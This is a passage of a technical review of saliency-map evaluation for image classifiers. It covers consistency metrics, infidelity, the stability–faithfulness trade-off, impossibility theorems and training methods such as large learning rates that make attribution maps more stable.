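Tomsett and colleagues then examined the metrics themselves, using an approach from psychology that checks whether a set of tests gives consistent results when different examiners run it. In their version, the network corresponds to the person being tested, each attribution method to a test, each image to an examiner, and the metric's values to the scores.

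One study compared two kinds of metric on a small CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. One is a version of the deletion test. The other changes one pixel at a time, restores it, and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting change in probability. The study tested four attribution methods and an edge detector, and replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

To check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

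$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. If the rankings disagree 80% as much as random ones would, $\alpha$ is 0.2.

A metric can have a low alpha even when one method clearly has the best average score. Suppose method A scores 1.00 on one image and 0.40 on nine others, while method B scores 0.45 on all ten. A has the higher average, 0.46, but B scores higher on nine of the ten images. B is probably the better choice for someone interpreting a single scan.

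Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of metric agreed about a given method's maps. They found that the metrics did not measure the same property, could be unreliable for individual maps, and were affected by details such as the replacement colour. Removing each pixel on its own can give a different answer from removing pixels in sequence, with each removed pixel left out. For example, if the classifier is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the image is (1.00, 0.99), setting either pixel alone to zero lowers the output by at most 0.01, but setting both to zero lowers it by 1.00.

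The experiments cover only one small network, so other metrics or networks may give more consistent results. Consistency is also only a minimum requirement, because a metric can be consistent without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric that scored maps by how much blue sky they highlight would rank the methods consistently if one of them usually highlighted the sky.

### Disturbing the metric

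MetaQuantus, a 2023 framework that Hedström and colleagues use to check their revised tests, also requires a metric to react to large disturbances. It disturbs the images, and separately the network's weights, by small and large amounts. After a small disturbance, the metric should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. After a large one, its scores should change and the methods should do worse. Each of these four requirements gives a value between 0 and 1, and the average is the metric's reliability score.

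Hedström and colleagues applied this to the original randomisation test and their two revisions, using four dataset-network combinations and four groups of attribution methods. In all 16 settings, one of the revisions did best, but the improvement was small. The scores averaged 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one.

These scores are low. A metric that returned the same numbers in every situation would score about 0.5, because it would fully meet the two requirements for small disturbances and fail the two for large ones. The revised tests score only moderately higher, and neither revision beat the original in every setting.

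### Does any ranking hold across metrics?

No attribution method has come first on every kind of test. Li and colleagues compared popular methods on faithfulness, object localisation, false positives, sensitivity to the network and class, and stability. None was best overall, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most measures. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. In the radiograph study, all eight methods failed at least one of the criteria, which also included whether separately trained networks produce similar maps.

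The 2026 results don't support a general ranking either. Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods under natural image changes in the tests by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, and was among the best on deletion for breast MRI scans. But it came last on deletion and insertion in Schinagl and colleagues' comparison. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different networks and compared Grad-CAM with different methods. But they show that a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

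Better metrics would remove only some of this disagreement. The plain gradient almost never overstated the importance of an irrelevant pasted object, yet it did worse than a random choice of pixels in the retraining test. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, while removal tests delete whole groups of pixels. A map can be accurate about one of these effects and misleading about the other, so the best method depends on which effect the user wants to measure.

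## Is a stable map a faithful one?

Stability alone can't make a map faithful. A map that gives every pixel of every image the same score is perfectly stable but contains no information about the network. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a map gets the best possible value on maximum sensitivity, their stability measure.

It is harder to decide whether a faithful map has to be stable. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists similar explanations for similar inputs among the criteria for a faithful method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that, in interpretability generally, robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. But if a network's dependence on the pixels changes abruptly between two similar images, a map that shows this dependence has to change abruptly too.

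### Tiny changes and removal

For the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and image A, (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map (1, 0) is faithful to tiny changes because it gives their exact effect on the output. It is unfaithful to removal. A user might expect from the map that deleting the first pixel would remove the whole output, but the output only falls from 1.00 to 0.99.

Yeh and colleagues propose a measure, infidelity, that makes the researcher choose the kind of change. It uses the map to predict how much the output will fall when the image changes, then compares the prediction with the actual fall:

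$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\, I \cdot M(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right) \big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $M(x)$ is the map, and $I$ is the change subtracted from the image, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Lower values are better. For maps that already include the pixel values, such as gradient times input, $I \cdot M(x)$ becomes the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

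The table compares three maps of image A. In the first column, the change darkens one of the two pixels by 0.001, and the values are in millionths. In the other columns, the change sets pixels to zero, and every choice of pixels is equally likely.

| Map | Darken one pixel slightly | Delete one pixel | Delete one pixel or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the gradient | 0 | 0.490 | 0.327 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.490 | 0 | 0.327 |
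| (0.34, 0.33) | 0.272 | 0.108 | 0.109 |

Each map has the lowest error in one column. The map (0.01, 0) predicts single deletions perfectly, but it predicts that deleting both pixels lowers the output by only 0.01, when the actual drop is 1.00. When the test includes deleting both pixels, (0.34, 0.33) is approximately the best possible map. No map can reach zero error on that test, because the effects of the two single deletions don't sum to the effect of deleting both.

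Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of these results. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when pixels are changed one at a time by infinitesimal amounts. The map made by occluding single pixels has the lowest infidelity when pixels are deleted one at a time. Under a particular weighting of all possible deletions, the map with the lowest infidelity consists of Shapley values, which average each pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be added. The Shapley values for image A are 0.505 and 0.495.

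In image B, (0.99, 1.00), the gradient flips to (0, 1), so a map that is faithful to tiny changes has to be unstable here. The best map for the last column only changes to about (0.33, 0.34), so a map has to be stable here to be faithful to this mixture of deletions.

### Does instability prove that a map is wrong?

Instability can reveal an unfaithful map when the maps are used to predict the effects of larger changes, such as deleting a pixel. Deleting the first pixel lowers the output by 0.01 in image A and not at all in image B, but the gradient maps predict falls of 1.00 and 0. Because the predictions differ by 1.00 and the true effects by only 0.01, at least one prediction must be wrong by 0.495 or more.

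Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the map changes much more between neighbouring images than the model's output does, both before and after the perturbation, the map for at least one of those images must have high infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly notes that a map's robustness depends partly on the curvature of the model's function, but that some methods produce maps that change faster than the function itself.

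### When smoothing improves both

If an unstable map is wrong about the effect of larger changes to the input, averaging the maps of nearby images may cancel some of the errors. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two features that responds to only one of them at a time, alternating between the two. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1), the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). If the second feature rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises from 16 to 18. The first gradient predicts no rise, and the second predicts a rise of 4. SmoothGrad over a large enough neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the correct rise of 2 and hardly changes between the two points.

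Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. If $M_k$ is the smoothed map and $k(x, z)$ is the weight of the neighbouring image $z$, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(M_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(M, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to the perturbation differs little between $x$ and its neighbours, relative to the errors in the neighbours' maps. $C_2$ is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.625, so the smoothed map's infidelity is at least 37.5% below the neighbours' average. With $C_1 = 0.09$ and the same $C_2$, the factor is 1.25 and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 0.25.

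The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. The table shows the average infidelity over 50 images per dataset when the test removes random squares, with the value for the SmoothGrad version in brackets. The last row is for a map that Yeh and colleagues computed to minimise this infidelity.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 (1.89) | 15.99 (13.94) | 0.25 (0.24) |
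| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 (1.72) | 16.03 (15.90) | 0.24 (0.23) |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 2.38 (1.88) | 15.99 (13.93) | 0.15 (0.15) |
| Optimised for square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Smoothing clearly helped on MNIST, but the gains on ImageNet were tiny. The paper says that SmoothGrad improved both infidelity and sensitivity for every method and dataset, but to two decimal places, guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet and gradient times input's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 didn't change.

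The optimised map had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet but was also the least stable, with a maximum sensitivity of 1.33, compared with 1.16 for gradient times input. Removing squares from an image is a large change, so even a map that is faithful to the effect of removing them may not be stable.

When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, the maps became steadily more stable, but their infidelity first fell and then rose. A very wide radius includes images to which the network responds differently, so the averaged map describes the original image less well.

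Lower infidelity also didn't always help people. In another experiment, each image had a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 16 people used the maps to judge which network relied on which.

| Method | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
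| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for removing one half | 0.00 | 88% |

Smoothing reduced the infidelity by about a third, but people still did no better than guessing. The optimised map had a large advantage because its perturbation, removing one half of the image, matched the question exactly. Each percentage comes from only 32 answers, but the gap between 53% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

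### When smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a map's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model already has robust maps. For other models, smoothing makes the maps more robust but can also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, argue that it holds for any model, and support it with experiments on six attribution methods and four kinds of network.

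The two results use different definitions of faithfulness. According to Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric is equivalent to gradient matching if the perturbations are Gaussian and Euclidean distance measures similarity. Gradient matching adds up the squared distance between the map and the true gradient:

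$$\int \left\| M(x) - \nabla f(x) \right\|_2^2 \, dx$$

As with the explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the plain gradient scores a perfect zero by definition, and any smoothing that changes the map worsens the score. A map that matches the gradient everywhere can stay the same across inputs only if the gradient is constant, as it is for a linear model. Stability and faithfulness therefore do trade off under this definition, but that doesn't show that smoothing makes maps worse at predicting the effects of larger changes.

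Smoothing by averaging the gradients of images A and B gives the map (0.5, 0.5). By gradient matching, this map is less faithful than A's own gradient, because its squared distance from that gradient is 0.5 instead of 0. But in a test that deletes one pixel or both, the averaged map is more faithful, with an infidelity of 0.162 compared with 0.327 for the gradient.

Tadesse and colleagues also describe function matching, which checks whether the pixel values, weighted by the scores, add up to the model's output. On a single image, this check is too weak to identify a good map. The gradient for image A matches the output exactly, since $1 \times 1.00 + 0 \times 0.99 = 1.00$. But the map (0, 1.01) matches it almost exactly too, even though it gives all the attribution to the other pixel.

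Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, report a similar trade-off, but they retrain the network instead of changing the image. They trained two ResNet50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the two networks' maps of the same image. SmoothGrad raised the average SSIM between the two maps from 0.163 for plain gradients to 0.227, and the top-500 overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either top 500) from 0.061 to 0.122. Fidelity, which they define as closeness to the unsmoothed map, fell as the noise level rose. As with gradient matching, the unsmoothed map scores best on this measure by definition. Two networks trained on different photographs may also rely on different features, in which case their maps should differ somewhat.

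Smoothing can also lower scores on the usual faithfulness tests. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that MeTFA, a stabilising method, slightly reduced the faithfulness of some maps on traditional metrics but significantly increased it on new "robust" versions of those metrics. The paper suggests that the original maps may have scored higher by overfitting to features or artefacts that don't survive noise. But if the network depends on such fragile features, a map that includes them is faithful, and removing them only makes the map better at describing how the network behaves under noise.

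Which of these properties matters depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people check whether a model complied with rules, while robust ones helped them predict what the model would do in other situations. Ye and Farnia likewise recommend fidelity for investigating a misclassification and stability for finding general patterns in the data.

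### Malware images

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, measured both stability and faithfulness on images made from malicious programs. They converted 17,000 programs from 17 families into images using eight encodings. The "grayscale" encoding turns each byte into the brightness of a pixel, while "bigram" encodings show how often each pair of bytes occurs. They trained a separate MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on each encoding and used Grad-CAM to explain its output for the true family.

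Their faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over 200 images per encoding. For stability, they added faint Gaussian noise to 50 images per encoding and calculated the Spearman correlation between the maps from before and after the change.

| Encoding | Faithfulness | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram polar | 0.229 | 0.687 | 60.9% |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.121 | 0.818 | 68.8% |
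| Byteclass | 0.118 | 0.944 | 53.6% |
| Bigram Cartesian | 0.106 | 0.835 | 60.1% |
| HIT | 0.095 | 0.889 | 53.2% |
| Spiral | 0.081 | 0.547 | 48.9% |
| Grayscale | 0.056 | 0.934 | 59.2% |
| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.053 | 0.917 | 43.3% |

The encoding with the most faithful maps was second to last on stability, and the two with the least faithful maps were the second and third most stable. Bhavikatti and Stamp call the stability ranking nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking and see a fundamental tension between the two properties. But the rank correlation is −0.33, and with eight encodings it would have to be about −0.74 to be statistically significant. Byteclass came first on stability and third on faithfulness, while Spiral did badly on both.

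The faithfulness scores also depend on the networks. Deletion areas were between 0.059 and 0.102 for every encoding, close to the 0.059 a network would get by giving all 17 families the same probability. Almost all the variation comes from insertion, which ranged from 0.131 to 0.294 and depends on how each network responds to a mostly blank image. The noise may have disturbed some networks' predictions more than others', and the study doesn't separate class-preserving changes from class-changing ones. It applies one attribution method to eight networks, so it can't show that making a given network's maps more stable would make them less faithful.

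### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that complete and linear attribution methods, a large group that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

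The problem arises even with a single pixel. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 0.6. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another model, $g$, equals $x$ up to 0.4, rises steeply to 0.7 at $x = 0.5$, and then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 for the baseline and 0.6 for the image, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the pixel a score of 0.6 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$.

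A user who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. If the user answers "brightening raises the output" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1 - p$ for $g$. Someone who ignores the map and guesses with the same probability does just as well. By linearity, the argument extends to each pixel of a model that sums many one-pixel functions like these.

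This model also shows how a map can be stable and still miss an abrupt change. If the pixel goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the Integrated Gradients score for $g$ only rises from 0.55 to 0.65, while the gradient jumps from 3 to −1. Both scores correctly give the total change in $g$ from the baseline, but they don't show that brightening the pixel further now lowers $g$ instead of raising it.

The theorems assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like $f$ and $g$. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model with a known baseline, dividing a pixel's score by its difference from the baseline gives the pixel's exact weight, if that difference isn't zero. The theorems also guarantee failure only in the worst case over the whole class. Integrated Gradients may still do better than guessing on a typical trained network, which may have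 few such sharp bends, or on questions that completeness answers directly, such as how much the output differs from the baseline's.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it, but it can also mislead. At a pixel value of 0.45, the gradient of $g$ is 3, yet brightening the pixel by 0.3 lowers the output from 0.55 to 0.45. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. For $g$, one more run with the pixel brightened by 0.3 shows that the output falls, which neither map could show.

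## What makes maps more stable, and what does it cost?

Researchers can make an attribution map more stable by changing how they compute it, as SmoothGrad does, or by changing the classifier so that its gradient varies less from image to image. Changing only the map does not affect the classifier's accuracy, but the map may then describe a smoother version of the classifier than the one in use. A changed classifier still has an exact gradient map, but it may be less accurate than the original or rely on different pixels.

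For the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the Lipschitz ratio between images A and B is 100. Replacing the maximum with its SoftPlus version at $\beta = 10$ (a softened maximum with temperature 0.1) lowers the ratio to about 5, because the gradient only moves from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). If someone uses the softened function only to make the map, the classifier still outputs 1.00 for image A, but the map explains a function that outputs 1.06. Using the softened function for classification as well removes this mismatch.

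The stable map can still mislead. Its score for the first pixel of image A is 0.525, but deleting that pixel lowers the softened output by only 0.07. More smoothing also makes the map less faithful in cases that were clear. At temperature 1, the ratio falls to 0.5, but the gradient for the image (1, 0) becomes (0.73, 0.27), although the original classifier depends only on the first pixel for that image.

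### Smoother activations and penalties

Most ways of changing the classifier add a term $\Omega$ to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \Omega\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. Smoother activations need no extra term. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with SoftPlus as a defence, because lowering SoftPlus's parameter $\beta$ lowers the upper bound on curvature.

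Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus after training avoids retraining, but it changes the output of every unit. At an input of 0, ReLU gives 0 and SoftPlus with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.69, and these differences can build up over dozens of layers. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, made this swap in a trained ResNet-50. The maps hardly changed under attack, but the network's accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Training with SoftPlus from the start gave 75% accuracy and maps that were nearly as stable.

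A gradient penalty discourages the network from responding strongly to any pixel:

$$\Omega = \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_x \log P_y(x) \big\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A curvature penalty uses the size of the Hessian instead. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, so researchers usually estimate it from two gradients:

$$\Omega = \lambda \left\| \frac{\nabla f(x + \kappa v) - \nabla f(x)}{\kappa} \right\|_2$$

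Here $\kappa$ is a small step and $v$ is a unit vector based on the signs of the gradient. This penalty measures only how fast the gradient changes along $v$, so the network may still be sharply curved in other directions. Another penalty uses the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which limits how far the map can change after a small step.

The two penalties can affect a map differently. Halving all of a network's logits halves the gradient and the Hessian, but leaves the pattern of the logit map exactly as unstable as before. To stabilise the pattern, training has to reduce the Hessian by a larger factor than the gradient.

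### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the nearby image that the network handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The change $\delta$ can alter each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. Training rewards the network for making the same correct prediction on all images within this limit, which discourages steep changes in its output but doesn't directly require the gradient to stay the same.

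Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more similar, by SSIM, before and after Gaussian noise. But relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse. They tried to repair this with an extra block after the first convolutional or residual block, which blurs the network's internal feature maps and adds the result back:

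$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$A$ is a stack of feature maps, $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur, and the learned convolution mixes the blurred maps. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and, in brackets, relative output stability for the plain gradient, where lower is better.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
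| Ordinary | 89.9% (11.03) | 90.9% (2.33) | 96.3% (2.74) |
| Adversarial | 79.9% (13.12) | 80.5% (2.55) | 70.8% (2.88) |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% (11.77) | 80.8% (2.54) | 66.6% (2.77) |

The loss of accuracy is large, especially on Imagenette, where the adversarially trained network also classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. The blurring lowered its accuracy by another four percentage points. The apparent loss of output stability is less certain. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 30% and its logits by 0.3, so the ratio of map change to logit change is 1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 20% and 0.1, the ratio rises to 2, although the map has become more stable. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less, so the smaller denominator may explain some of the worse scores.

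Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 people, who rated those from the blurred network as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. The blurring didn't reduce faithfulness on ROAD, a removal test.

Some methods penalise changes in the map directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add this loss, among others, to the usual one:

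$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_4 \big\| M(x) - M(x_{\text{adv}}) \big\|_2$$

The training method EGAT separately measures how much the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps differ between an image and its attacked version. It increased training time by 16%. A ResNet-50 trained with EGAT classified 98.2% of attacked images correctly on one dataset, compared with 38.5% after ordinary training.

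The results for EGAT's maps were mixed. Removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability of the class more than after ordinary training on seven of eight datasets, but keeping only those pixels preserved less of it on seven of eight. EGAT also trains the maps to resemble a greyscale copy of the photograph, which it uses as an easily computed guide to where the object is. Such a map may look sensible because it resembles the photograph, but a bright area, such as a white wall, may not matter to the class.

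### Protecting the ranking of the top pixels

Two maps can be close in overall distance but highlight different pixels. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows one map at a distance of 0.07 from the original that shares only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, and another at a distance of 0.10 that shares 92%.

Low curvature doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because two scores may be almost equal to begin with. If one pixel scores 0.50 and another 0.49, a shift of 0.02 in either can reverse their order. If the second scores 0.30, the same shift makes no difference. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore measure the average gap between two pixels' scores along straight lines from the image to its neighbours. They call this the thickness, $\Theta_{ij}$, and show that, to a first approximation,

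$$\Theta_{ij} \ge (M_i - M_j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \| H_i - H_j \|_2$$

$M_i$ is pixel $i$'s score, $H_i$ describes how that score changes with the image, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance to a neighbour. With a gap of 0.10, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a difference of 0.2 between $H_i$ and $H_j$, the average gap is at least 0.05. Their training method, R2ET, widens the gaps between the top $k$ pixels and the rest while reducing the curvature:

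$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathcal{L} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} (M_i - M_j) + \lambda_2 \| H \|_2 \Big]$$

This avoids searching for an adversarial image at every training step. A variant compares the top $k$ pixels only with the next $k$, since pixels far down the ranking are unlikely to enter the top $k$.

The table shows the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked after an attack on the ranking. The MNIST network compares two digits, and the CIFAR-10 network is an ordinary classifier.

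| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| SoftPlus | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Curvature penalty only | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| Gaps only | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| Gaps and curvature | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Gaps only, nearest pixels | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| Gaps and curvature, nearest pixels | 85.3% | 78.0% |

Protecting the ranking helps, but the estimated curvature penalty does nearly as well on images. The best ranking-based result is only 0.5 percentage points ahead on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Widening the gaps can stabilise the ranking without a curvature penalty, but on CIFAR-10 this worked only when training focused on the nearest pixels.

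The poor result for adversarial training isn't strong evidence against it, because Chen and colleagues used a fast version that searches for each attack in a single step, and they acknowledge that it gives unstable results. They tested the exact Hessian penalty and the eigenvalue penalty only on tabular data, because both required too much computation for images.

### A larger learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that ordinary training can produce much more stable maps without any penalty if the learning rate is large enough. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update to the weights.

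Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $\frac{1}{2}a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta a)w$. The weight approaches the minimum only if $\eta a$ is below 2; otherwise each step overshoots by at least as much as the last. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a learning rate of 0.5. Earlier work derived a similar limit for networks, under simplifying assumptions:

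$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) \le \frac{2}{\eta}$$

$G_\theta$ approximates the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, and the trace adds up its eigenvalues.

This limits how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, but attribution maps depend on how the output changes with the pixels. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values. For a single unit $g(w \cdot x)$, the derivatives are

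$$\nabla_w g = g'(w \cdot x)\, x, \qquad \nabla_x g = g'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

If the output responds weakly to changes in the weights, it also responds weakly to changes in the pixels, unless the weights are large compared with the pixel values. For a whole network, a factor $c(x)$ compares the strength of the signal in each layer with that layer's weights and sensitivity to the image.

The last step uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the logit. When the network is confident, the Hessian of the negative log-probability is approximately

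$$H_x \approx J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(P) - PP^\top\big) J$$

where the rows of $J$ are the logit gradients for all classes and $P$ is the list of probabilities. Smaller logit gradients therefore give a lower limit on the input curvature, of roughly $2/(c\,\eta)$. Using log-probabilities also allows an attacker to follow second derivatives in a ReLU network without first replacing its activations.

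The argument assumes that training is close to convergence and that $c(x)$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Even then, a lower upper bound on curvature doesn't guarantee lower curvature. If a small learning rate allows curvature up to 10 and a large one up to 4, the actual values could be 1 and 3. Lower curvature might also come from a smaller gradient, which would leave the map's pattern as unstable as before. The case for a large learning rate therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

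### How much did the learning rate help?

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the angle $\alpha$ between the maps before and after an optimised change to the image, so a change of scale doesn't count:

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) - \gamma \big\| \log P(x) - \log P(x+\delta) \big\|_2$$

The last term penalises changes in the class probabilities. The table gives average results for plain gradient maps on Imagenette. For the transformer, the activation changes used GELU instead of SoftPlus to replace ReLU. Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps the loss low even after the most harmful small change to the weights.

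| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 $R$ | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
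| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

An $R$ of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. On the ResNet-50, the large learning rate was as effective as the gradient penalty, and training with the penalty took about four times as long. The large learning rate also made other maps more stable, reducing $R$ from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.10 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients. The transformer became unstable when every layer used the same large learning rate, so its final classifier layer used a tenth of the rate used in the rest of the network.

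The comparison favours the large learning rate because the ResNet-50 using it was trained at 0.5, while the ordinary network and all the rival methods were trained at 0.005. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the rate low for the other methods because several of them failed to train at higher rates. The ordinary network was also six percentage points less accurate than the one trained at 0.5, so someone who already chooses the learning rate for accuracy may have little left to gain.

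The attack may also have missed the worst changes. Under random changes, $R$ was 0.23 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.15 with the large learning rate. That 0.15 is higher than the 0.10 from the optimised attack, so either the random changes were larger or the attack, which took only ten steps, fell well short of the worst case.

Results on smaller images were less consistent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced $R$ from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18 and the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. The large learning rate made the Integrated Gradients maps slightly less stable. For a small transformer on STL-10, which has little training data, $R$ hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.65. All the networks started from random weights, so the experiments don't show whether a large learning rate would help when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

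### Why attention maps often don't benefit

Attention maps show how much weight a transformer's attention layers give to each patch of the image. Most of these maps don't use the gradient of the output, so lowering the input curvature doesn't necessarily make them more stable. Softmax also makes the weights add up to 1, so a layer can give one patch more weight only by giving others less.

How far such a map can change depends on how evenly the weights are spread. With four patches, nearly even weights of (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) can change to (0.24, 0.28, 0.24, 0.24), a distance of only 0.06. If the layer can concentrate its weight on one patch, the weights can go from (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01), a distance of 1.36. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. They show that the lower the entropy a layer can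 reach, the more its map can change. This result limits how far the map can change but doesn't predict how far it will, because a sharply focused map may still be stable. Larger learning rates tend to lower the entropy.

The first two columns of the table compare learning rates for the ordinary ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. The other two are for a version that replaces softmax with attention scores that needn't add up to 1. Rollout and flow both trace attention through successive layers. All values are $R$, so lower is more stable.

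| Attention map | Softmax, lower rate | Softmax, large rate | No softmax, lower rate | No softmax, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

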